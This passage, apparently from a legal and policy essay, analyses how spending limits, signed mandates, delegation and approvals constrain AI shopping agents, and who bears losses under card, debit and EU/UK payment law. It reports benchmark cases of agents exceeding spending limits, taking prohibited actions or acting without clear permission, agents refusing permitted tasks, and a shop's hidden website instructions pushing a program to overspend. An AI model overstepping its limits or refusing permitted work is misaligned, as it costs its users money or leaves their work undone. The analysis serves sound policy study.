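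The guarantee is much weaker for a broad mandate. A manipulated household program could spend the full $400 on overpriced groceries or unwanted items, then do the same under the next month's mandate. It could misspend up to $4,800 over a year, and the customer might not notice if each order looks fairly normal.

Price limits also fail to catch fraud at normal prices. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses, and all of them paid dishonest suppliers. Some suppliers inflated their prices but stayed within the range that honest suppliers charged. Others agreed a deal and then delivered too little or sent defective goods. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money that went to dishonest suppliers. A mandate can record what the seller has promised to deliver, but no check before payment can confirm that the seller will deliver it.

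A limit on payment also does not always limit what the customer has agreed to. If the program accepts a year's subscription at $30 a month, the first payment is within a $100 limit, but the customer may owe $360. AP2 has no constraint on the seller's terms that would prevent this.

The agent can also buy the wrong thing for her. When Shimizu and colleagues told the models that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time if its price was below the ceiling. They seem to have treated the ceiling as permission to buy anything cheaper. Principals in older cases about special agents had less of this problem, because an agent sent for "number two oats" had to bring back that grade of oats.

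An enforced limit is therefore best understood as a cap on how much a mistake can cost. It works well if the customer is willing to lose the whole amount, but badly if she sets it high and assumes the agent will use good judgement below it.

### Limits that change

A company may change a limit while an agent is still working under it. Suppose a procurement agent checks its $20,000 limit only once, at the start of a job, and misses the company's later cut to $10,000. It could then approve a $15,000 order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to govern their agents continuously. This should include checking that the agents use current limits.

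*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests a similar problem. A supervisor asks an AI agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice that the agent can look up lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse in the version where the notice is already in force, and approve in the version where it takes effect later. An agent that refuses everything fails the second version, so the pair tests whether the agent has read the notice's effective date.

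The benchmark has 375 task variants, most of them about matters other than payment limits, such as privacy and access to records. Across all of them, GPT-6 Astra avoided prohibited actions in 99.1% of the runs where it should have held back, but failed to complete 15.8% of the tasks that were allowed. Seed 2.1 Turbo took a prohibited action in 37.3% of the runs where it should have held back. Zhao and Lin also removed the deciding record from some tasks, so the agent could not tell whether it had permission. Six models went ahead in 10.3% of those runs, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that the action was forbidden. Most of the difference came from four privacy tasks, three of which required a complete running total.

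The best way to handle a changed limit is to check each payment, as it is made, against a system that holds the current figure. A company can do this fairly easily when it controls both the agent and the payment system. It is harder when the limit is in a signed mandate that sellers and payment companies check for themselves, because the old mandate still looks valid after the company has changed the limit.

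In agency law, a human buyer keeps actual authority until he has notice that the principal has reduced it, so a company that cuts his limit without telling him cannot blame him for using the old one. It is hard to say what counts as notice to a program. Updating a database that the program reads before each order should be enough, but updating one that it read only on its first day of use seems much less like notice.

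### Expiry and revocation

A mandate that expires soon is less likely to be out of date, but a standing instruction has to last, so the customer also needs a way to revoke it.

Revocation works only if verifiers find out about it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company that sells an authorisation system, would let a verifier rely on a recent signed snapshot of which authorities are still valid for a low-risk payment, but require it to check the current status for a high-risk one. The paper acknowledges that a revoked agent could still make payments until the snapshot becomes too old to use. A customer might reasonably accept an hour's delay for groceries but not for a wire transfer, which is hard to reverse.

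Cancelling the mandate may also fail to stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the technical research, point out that a helper agent can keep working after the main agent's plan has changed, and that a delayed action can still take place after its approval has ended. If the customer revokes the household mandate on Tuesday, an order that her program queued on Monday could still go out on Wednesday unless something checks the mandate again before payment.

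Some systems allow several people to authorise the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe one in which the agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains. This is sensible for a couple who share a shopping program, because one of them should still be able to use it to buy groceries after the other cancels. But it could surprise the person who cancelled if they thought they had turned the program off.

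### Limits that run down

A cumulative limit is harder to obey than a price ceiling because the agent must keep track of what it has already spent. In one task from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a business had a credit facility of $40,000. It had already borrowed $11,313.78 and committed another $21,000 to two drafts and a reservation, which left $7,686.22 for paying suppliers. All 32 attempts exceeded that amount. In 31 of them the agent ordered payments of $19,000, which is what remains if the money already borrowed is left out. An agent can therefore have the correct limit and still miscalculate how much of it is left. *Bank-World* discusses this task because models failed it, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are.

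Ordinary software can do this subtraction reliably, but spending can still exceed the limit when two orders arrive together. Suppose the household program has spent $330 of its $400 and sends a $50 order to the grocer and a $60 order to the pharmacy at the same moment. If the software checks both orders against the remaining $70 before recording either payment, it approves both, and the total comes to $440.

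Blackburn and colleagues prevent overspending by reserving money before approving a payment. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left for the month when two payments of $4,000 arrive together. The system handles the requests one at a time. It sets aside $4,000 for the first and rejects the second because only $1,000 remains. If the first payment fails, the system releases the money. If it is unclear whether the payment went through, the system has to find out before trying again, since a retry could pay the seller twice.

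This works only if a single record covers all the spending. If a customer lets her program use cards from two companies, each company might keep its own running total without seeing the other's. Using one card for the household mandate avoids this.

AP2's rule against reusing an open mandate has a related weakness. It is meant to stop the agent from buying the same shoes at two shops, but it works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 otherwise assumes that the agent may be working for an attacker. A shop cannot tell that another shop received the same mandate a minute earlier. The credential provider can more easily catch the second purchase because it must approve both payments.

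### Passing the task to another agent

A shopping program may pass part of its task to another program, such as one that specialises in groceries. The common law has long disfavoured such delegation, and its traditional maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). A principal who trusts one agent's judgement has not agreed to rely on the judgement of a stranger the agent picks.

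The rule has always had exceptions. An agent may hand over mechanical tasks, and may appoint a subagent if the principal has allowed it. Section 3.15 of the 2006 Restatement requires actual or apparent authority for such an appointment. An assistant sent to buy brown shoes can let a courier carry them home, but he shouldn't send his cousin to choose the pair. Permission can also be implied. If a customer uses a service that openly sends grocery orders to a partner company's agent, she has probably accepted this. But she has a good objection if the service quietly picks an agent she has never heard of.

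Engineers have concentrated on a different safeguard, ensuring that authority can only shrink as it passes along. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires each delegation in a chain to be narrower than the one before, and lets it carry conditions such as an expiry time. For every action, the system checks which agent is asking and what authority that agent has received through the chain. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar safeguard that uses signed credentials. The holder of a credential can add restrictions before passing it on but cannot remove any. Racioppi's Mandato has the same rule. If the household program has authority to spend $400, it could authorize a grocery agent to spend $300 at one shop until 20 December. The grocery agent could then authorize a third agent to spend $100 but not $350.

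Making each grant smaller than the original limit does not necessarily keep the total within it. The household program, with its $400 limit, could authorize a grocery agent to spend $300 and a pharmacy agent to spend another $300, for a total of $600. The agents need to share a single budget, so that each payment reduces what remains for all of them.

The old maxim against redelegation protects the principal's choice of agent. Shrinking the authority passed on, even with a shared budget, limits only how much the new agent can do, so a careless grocery agent with $300 can still waste all of it. It therefore makes sense to forbid redelegation altogether for narrow errands, as the company in Blackburn and colleagues' example does. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, although its designers think the protocol could support it.

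### One approval covers one purchase

The example in *Provable Authority* concerns an imaginary company called Acme, whose finance director, Jane, has delegated some payments to a procurement agent. The company has set these limits:

| Payment | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to an approved cloud-services vendor, and no more than $25,000 a month in total | The agent alone |
| Up to $25,000, if it is outside the agent's limits | Jane |
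| More than $25,000 and up to $100,000 | Jane and a second approver |

The figure of $25,000 sets two different limits. It is the most the agent can spend in a month, and also the amount above which Jane needs a colleague to agree to a single payment.

The agent pays a routine invoice of $3,800 without asking anyone. Later it prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. It has no authority to make this payment, but it may propose it to people who have that authority. Jane and the second approver both agree, and the payment goes ahead. The agent's own limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000, so it has to ask again if the next invoice is for $5,001.

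In agency law, the approval gives the agent a new special authority for one payment and does not change its continuing authority. Blackburn and colleagues enforce this by tying each approval to a hash of the exact payment, including the amount and the destination. If a fraudster changes the vendor's bank account after Jane has approved, the hash no longer matches and both people must approve again. The approvers also need authority of their own. A junior colleague who clicks "yes" gives the agent no authority, and Jane cannot approve a $120,000 payment however sure she is about it.

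If Jane approved ten $6,000 invoices from the same vendor without question, a court could find that she had enlarged a human assistant's actual authority, just as a customer could by paying an overspent household bill every month. The vendor might also come to expect that such orders were authorised. Acme's software would still stop the eleventh payment, but the vendor could argue that Acme had led it to believe the agent could place the order. Jane can avoid that argument by raising the limit or telling the vendor that each large order needs her approval.

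### The cost of asking

Because human approval is so precise, a customer could require it for every purchase, and many people say they would like to. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers and say how far an agent should go without checking with them. Even when the item suited the shopper, was returnable, had a normal price and came with good information, 37 of 63 answers were against buying it automatically. The participants often disagreed with one another and weren't spending their own money, but their caution fits the low take-up of automatic buying.

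People are less careful when answering an agent's requests than when writing its rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote standing rules for an AI agent. They chose "ask" for most rules, but when the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request, so the rules had mostly postponed the decision to a point when it was easier to say yes.

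A careless approval can leave the customer worse off than no approval. If the program buys $140 shoes despite a $100 limit, she can argue that she never authorised the purchase. But if she taps "approve" on a screen showing $140, she has authorised it. A service that asks her to approve every purchase may therefore reduce her protection while increasing its own, because it will have a record of her approving each mistake.

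Asking the shopper to confirm only some purchases seems to work better. Shimizu and colleagues tested a second, cheaper model that only judged whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If the information didn't, the shopper had to confirm the purchase. With the most permissive instructions, this produced 181 requests, compared with 657 when the agent asked before every purchase. It also stopped every purchase for which the researchers had deliberately made the evidence weak. Real product pages are messier than the short summaries in the test, so results would probably be worse in a real shop.

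A model can safely do this job even though AP2 keeps models out of its checks, as long as the fixed limits still apply afterwards. If a seller fools the second model, the customer is not asked a question she should have been, but the payment still cannot exceed her mandate.

The questions could also be tailored to the individual. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 30 to 40 of a person's answers, and it predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. The model is useful for deciding when to ask, but not good enough to decide what the agent may spend. It would be wrong for about one purchase in five, and a customer hasn't conveyed permission to anyone just because a model predicts she would give it.

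For the household instruction, a reasonable arrangement would let the program reorder familiar products from the usual shops without asking, within the monthly budget. It would ask her about a new seller, a sharp price rise, a subscription or anything she could not return. She would get no questions most weeks, so she would be more likely to read the ones she did get.

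## Who bears the loss when an AI purchase exceeds its authority

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to spend at most $100 on a pair of shoes, and it buys a $140 pair with her credit card. Even if agency or contract law lets her reject the purchase, the shop already has the money. Whether she gets it back depends largely on payment rules, which differ between countries and between credit and debit cards. The loss may fall on her, the shop, a payment company or the company that provides the agent.

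Often the shop accepts returns, so she can send the shoes back and lose only the postage. If it doesn't, a customer who likes the shoes may want only the extra $40 back, while one who would never have bought them at that price will want the whole $140.

### Credit cards and the $50 cap

In the United States, federal law caps a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized use" at $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines this as use by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. If a thief orders goods online with only a stolen card number, the cardholder owes nothing, because the official commentary allows no liability when nobody presents the card or some other sufficient identification.

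The customer gave the program her card details herself. According to the commentary, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person exceeds the authority given. The liability ends only when the cardholder tells the card company that the person may no longer use the card. If a court treated the program or its provider like the coworker, the customer would owe the card company the full $140. She would also owe it if the court treated the program as a tool, because she would then have used the card herself, and the definition of unauthorized use requires use by somebody else.

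Keeping the shoes would weaken her claim further, because she would have received a benefit. She has a better argument if a dishonest shop hid instructions on its website that made the program overspend. The commentary counts a transaction as unauthorised if a person initiated it through fraud, although the shop could reply that the program initiated the payment and the shop only influenced it.

Businesses may have less protection. If a card company issues ten or more cards for an organisation's employees, the company and the organisation can agree to set the liability cap aside. A firm should therefore check its card agreement before giving its procurement program a company card.

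### A $500 limit and a $5,300 bill

The leading case on a helper who ignores a spending limit is *Martin v. American Express, Inc.*, decided by the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals in 1978. In April 1975, Robert Martin lent his card to E. L. McBride, a business associate he did not know very well, for a joint venture. Martin said he had told McBride to charge no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing beforehand not to let the account go above $1,000. In June he received a statement for about $5,300. McBride returned the card and disappeared, and American Express sued Martin.

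Martin argued that McBride had exceeded his authority, as many principals had argued successfully in the older cases about special agents. Judge Bradley held Martin liable for the whole bill. Bradley saw no place for common-law agency principles, but he also reasoned that McBride's authority "remained apparent" after he broke the limit, which is an idea from agency law. His practical argument is better. If a private limit reduced the cardholder's liability, a dishonest cardholder could let friends run up hundreds of dollars in charges and then pay only $50. Bradley did not suspect Martin of this, and thought him "the victim of his own generosity".

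The Second Circuit reached a similar result with more careful reasoning in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991). PHH had leased a corporate jet to Towers and issued it a card for fuel and other aircraft costs. Towers let the chief pilot, Fred Schley, use the card at least for flights by its own executives. Schley also charged about $89,026 for fuel on charter flights for other clients, although another company had agreed to pay for that fuel.

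Judge Newman held that Congress had brought agency law into the statute by defining unauthorised use in terms of authority. Schley and a Towers officer disagreed about what Towers had told Schley, so Newman could not assume that Schley had actual authority. But the fuel sellers had good reason to think he did. Aircraft owners customarily left such cards with their pilots, the card carried the jet's registration number, and Schley had already used it properly to fuel the same jet. Only the passengers were different, and that gave the fuel sellers no reason to ask questions.

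Courts in Louisiana, Ohio, Washington and Wisconsin had followed *Martin* and held that lending a card for one purpose gives the borrower apparent authority to make other charges. Newman sensibly declined to decide whether it always does. Schley looked like a general agent for fuelling the jet, so the result fits the ordinary rule about limits that sellers cannot see. McBride had a much narrower job, and Bradley did not consider what any particular seller had believed about him.

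The shoe shop has less evidence of authority than the fuel sellers, but it has the customer's card details, her address and an order for one pair at the marked price. If she gave the program the card, those are probably enough for apparent authority, because even an agent on a single errand then brings the shop something that came from the principal. This is a large change from the traditional rule, under which a shop that knew her only through a human assistant would have had to ask her whether the purchase was authorized.

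### Telling the card company about the limit

Martin's letter did not help him because Bradley knew of no law, contract or trade custom that required a card company to enforce such a limit, and thought the burden could be "potentially disastrous". Newman agreed that notice to the card company is not notice to the seller. A customer with a running account at one shop can tell the shop what her assistant may buy. But a card works at a vast number of shops, and Newman thought it "totally unrealistic" to expect the card company to pass on every cardholder's restrictions. Newman advised taking the card back or cancelling it.

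Courts have disagreed about who bears the loss after a cardholder reports that someone should no longer use the card. In *Hochstadt v. Southeast Services, Inc.*, an employer lent his card to an employee purely as identification at a car rental agency, which would otherwise have required a $250 deposit. The court called this "a limited agency" and held that the card company bore the risk of any charges made after it had notice of the misuse. In *Cities Service Co. v. Pailet*, a Louisiana court also distinguished between charges made before and after the cardholder's notice, and the company could not recover the later ones. But in *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones*, a Utah court held that a wife's notice to her bank did not make her husband's later charges unauthorised. She had kept her own card for about three months after giving notice.

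The current federal commentary supports the Florida and Louisiana results when the cardholder withdraws permission altogether. It does not mention a cardholder who wants the helper to continue within a limit, as Martin did. Telling a card company to block the program would therefore protect the customer better than telling it that the program may spend up to $100.

Signed mandates weaken the reasons Bradley and Newman gave. Under AP2, the company that supplies the card details checks the $100 limit itself, so it does not have to write to any shops. A court might still follow *Martin*, since the definition of unauthorised use has not changed. If the company had promised to block payments above the customer's limit but let this one through, her safer claim would be for breach of contract.

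### Debit cards

Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, at first seems more favourable to the customer. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the rule's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition does not mention apparent authority, so what the shop believed should not matter.

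The next part of the definition removes most of that advantage. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given the means of access to the account, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised, so Martin would have lost with a debit card too. Calling the program a tool does not help the consumer either, because she would then have initiated the transfer herself.

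As a result, a customer who is careless with her PIN can be better off than one who entrusts it to a helper. According to the CFPB, a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers can be up to $50, up to $500 or unlimited, depending on circumstances such as when the transfer occurs. Writing the PIN on the card does not increase her liability for a thief's transfers. But if she gives the card and PIN to a helper who overspends, neither limit applies and she bears the whole excess.

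### Undoing an error

The customer might do better to challenge the contract itself. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo an electronic transaction that resulted from her own error in dealing with another party's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other party that she did not intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have used or benefited from them.

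The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies this right to mistaken purchases by AI agents. It points out that companies cannot remove the right through their terms, which is one reason many services still ask the user to confirm an order.

The wording of § 10 is narrower than this suggests. It plainly covers a customer who types 11 pairs instead of one on a website with no review page. But a customer who correctly set a $100 limit that her own program ignored made no error. The shop's website probably also had a review page, which her program clicked through. She could reply that only the program had a chance to correct the order there. A court might accept this, but shops would then pay for faults in their customers' software that they could do little to prevent.

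Another part of § 10 may prove more useful, and it protects companies as well as individuals. When the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the transaction if the procedure would have revealed the problem. The official comment gives the example of a buyer whose own computer system turns an order for 100 items into one for 1,000.

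If a customer and a shop had agreed to use signed mandates and the shop skipped its check, the customer could argue that she was in the same position as that buyer. The argument is strongest when the order has the wrong shoes or quantity, which the shop can check. It is weaker when the price exceeds the $100 limit, because AP2 sends that limit to the payment companies. The shop could also object that § 10 concerns errors in transmission, and the program sent the order it had chosen.

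### Consent and authentication in the European Union

A European customer would rarely need payment law to return the shoes. In the EU and the UK, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the customer may have to pay for the return. The right has exceptions, including goods made to order and hotel rooms for particular dates, so it would not help with a non-refundable stay like the one Meta's assistant Muse booked.

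When she cannot cancel, who bears the loss depends largely on whether she consented to the payment. The law firm Ashurst explains that under PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her payment provider. Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) says such an agreement can generally allow consent to a series of payments. She could therefore let a program make several purchases without consenting to each one separately.

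PSD2 also requires "strong customer authentication" for many online payments. The payer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is, such as her face. The authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. If she approves €100 to the shoe shop, the code will not work for €140 or for a different shop.

This protects a single approved purchase very well, but it suits a standing instruction badly because nobody knows the amounts or the sellers when the consumer gives the instruction. Pinsent Masons, writing about the same requirements in UK law, considers them poorly suited to autonomous agents that make multiple payments for a consumer.

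Shops can collect some later payments under an earlier agreement without authenticating the customer again. PSD2 separately gives her eight weeks to reclaim an authorised payment of this kind if she had not agreed to an exact amount and the shop took more than she could reasonably have expected. A €140 charge after a €100 instruction arguably qualifies. Her bank could answer that €140 is in line with her earlier spending, which the rule takes into account.

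### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace PSD2. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 (Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee then approved the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament expects to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). If the regulation is published in early 2027, the main refund rules would take effect between November 2028 and January 2029.

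An April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would give customers a right that Martin lacked. Payment providers would have to let a customer set a maximum for each payment or for a period, and refuse any payment that exceeded it. They could not change the limit on their own. If the customer raised the limit remotely, the increase would take effect after four hours unless she had adjusted or opted out of the delay.

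The limit applies to a card or other means of payment, not to a particular errand. A €100 limit meant for the program would therefore also stop the customer from buying a €200 coat with the same card. She could avoid this by giving the program its own card, which would also make its spending easier to check.

Without such a limit, she and her bank could still disagree about consent. Under the April text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. She would say she never consented to €140, and the bank would say she consented, in the form they had agreed, when she connected the program to her account.

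The text puts the burden of proof on the bank, and a record of successful authentication is not necessarily enough to meet it. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, though it may investigate first if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence. A customer who gave the program her banking password might raise that suspicion, because users must take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe.

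The regulation's new refund for impersonation fraud covers consumers who pay because a fraudster pretended to be their own payment provider, so it would not help if a dishonest shoe shop fooled the program.

### Britain's open questions

The UK still has payment rules derived from PSD2. HM Treasury asked in *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that banks may be nervous because they must refund unauthorised payments unless they can prove gross negligence or deception, yet they may have no way to validate that a customer authorised what their AI agent did.

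Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes cases that are harder to judge than the overspend on shoes, where the customer had stated a figure. A program might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose an unsuitable product because its data was out of date. The payment may pass every authentication check even though the customer would never have agreed to it.

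Ashfords advises providers to turn the customer's consent into limits that the system can apply, and to give her a reliable way to pause or revoke that consent. They should also keep a record of her instruction, the permissions in force, the information the program relied on and why it did or did not ask for confirmation. This record would help a court decide whether the program misread a clear instruction or was given a vague one. Since the provider writes and stores the record, customers would need a right to see it.

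### When the agent cannot pay

If a human assistant orders the $140 shoes and the customer is not liable, the shop can sue the assistant for breaking his implied promise, or warranty, that he had authority. Under § 6.10 of the 2006 Restatement, the damages include the benefit the shop would have received from the contract. If the shop can resell the shoes for only $110, the assistant owes the shop the $30 difference.

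An agent who lacks authority can be liable even if he honestly believed he had it. In *Collen v. Wright* (1857), an English court made the estate of a dead land agent pay a would-be tenant, although the agent had believed that he could grant the lease. But the promise of authority does not protect a shop that knew the assistant lacked authority, or a shop that he had told he was making no such promise. The shop also does not need the promise when apparent authority binds the customer, because it can then claim the price from her.

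The warranty matters most with special agents, since their principals escape liability more often. A program cannot replace the assistant here, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. A court might treat the provider as claiming authority, particularly if the provider's system sends the order. The provider could probably avoid this by telling sellers that it gives no such warranty.

Providers often disclaim liability for the loss in their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum lists disclaimers of responsibility for transactions between users and sellers among the ways providers manage their risk, along with confirmation prompts, purchase limits and logs. A disclaimer that puts every loss on the user may fail if a court finds it unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. It also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a shop that has no contract with the provider could still bring a claim.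 Ashfords warns that every company involved may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody who accepts responsibility.

Card networks may fill part of this gap before courts do. Their rules bind banks and sellers and determine when a bank can reverse a payment through a chargeback. FBT Gibbons expects networks and payment processors to shape the market if they decide that some kinds of delegated purchase are too risky or too hard to dispute fairly. Pinsent Masons reports that the payment processor Worldpay has already adjusted its fraud and chargeback practices for purchases by AI agents, and that eBay has restricted some agents.

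The $140 purchase does not fit easily into the usual kinds of chargeback. Nobody stole the card, and the shop delivered the shoes the program ordered at the listed price. If the customer reports the charge as fraud, the shop may lose the money even though it did nothing wrong. A separate category for purchases outside a signed mandate would be more accurate, and the bank could decide such disputes by comparing the payment with the limits in the customer's mandate.

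### Dividing the loss

Ashfords rejects making users bear the loss from every payment that the system technically permitted, because they would have trouble trusting it. It also rejects making providers pay for every result a user did not expect, because useful services might become uneconomic. The main options between these extremes treat a narrow mandate to buy shoes quite differently from a broad one to buy household supplies.

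| Who pays | $140 shoes under a $100 mandate | $190 of gift cards under a $400 household mandate |
|---|---|---|
| A seller or payment company that should have checked the signed mandate | The company that missed the limit pays | The customer pays, because the order passes every check |
| The provider, for errors of interpretation | The provider pays | The provider pays if no careful buyer would count gift cards as household supplies |
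| The user, up to the limit in the mandate | She bears at most $100 | She bears all $190 |

Making sellers bear the loss when an AI agent exceeds a limit they could have checked resembles the old duty to ask a special agent's principal about the agent's authority. It is fairer than the old duty because software can check a signed limit in a moment, an option the supplier in the New Jersey bond case didn't have. But the loss should fall on whichever company received the relevant limit. A payment company receives the price limit, not the shop, so the payment company should bear the loss when a purchase exceeds that limit.

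The rule also cannot apply to a shop that sees only an ordinary customer session and no mandate. If accepting mandates exposed small shops to new losses, some would refuse AI purchasing agents. Payment companies are better able to run the checks and absorb the loss when one occasionally fails.

Making the provider pay for the loss would replace the human agent's warranty of authority. Providers choose the model, can test it and can spread the cost of rare mistakes over many customers. The best models now almost always obey a stated price ceiling, so a provider that uses one of them should be able to promise cheaply to cover breaches of narrow mandates. That promise would also discourage providers from choosing a less reliable model to save money.

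A broad mandate makes it much harder to say what counts as an error. A customer who regrets buying an expensive detergent could always claim that the program had misunderstood "keep the household supplied". A court could ask what a careful human buyer would have understood, a test that would excuse the detergent but not the gift cards. Providers might respond by asking customers for approval more often, but customers tend to give it too easily.

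Capping the user's share at $100 is the easiest rule to explain, but somebody still has to bear the other $40 of a $140 purchase. If the user could also keep the $140 shoes, she would get them at a price the shop never offered. It seems fairer to let her return the shoes for a full refund or keep them and pay $140.

For broad mandates, a cap equal to the spending limit protects the customer very little, since most bad purchases will be within it. A fixed $50 share, like the one for stolen credit cards, would protect her better. She would lose $50 on the gift cards and the provider would lose $140. But she would have less reason to read her statements, and a dishonest customer could spend the gift cards and blame the program. Bradley had the same worry about cardholders and their friends in *Martin*. The customer should therefore have to hand over whatever the program bought before anyone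 compensates her.

These rules could work together. A payment company that missed a signed limit, a provider whose program misread a clear instruction, and a customer who chose a vague instruction need not share every loss equally. For the shoes, both the payment company and the provider may be at fault, and the customer should not have to work out which to pursue. The April text of the EU regulation offers a useful model. When a customer claims that a payment initiated through a separate company was unauthorised, her bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from that company if it was responsible.
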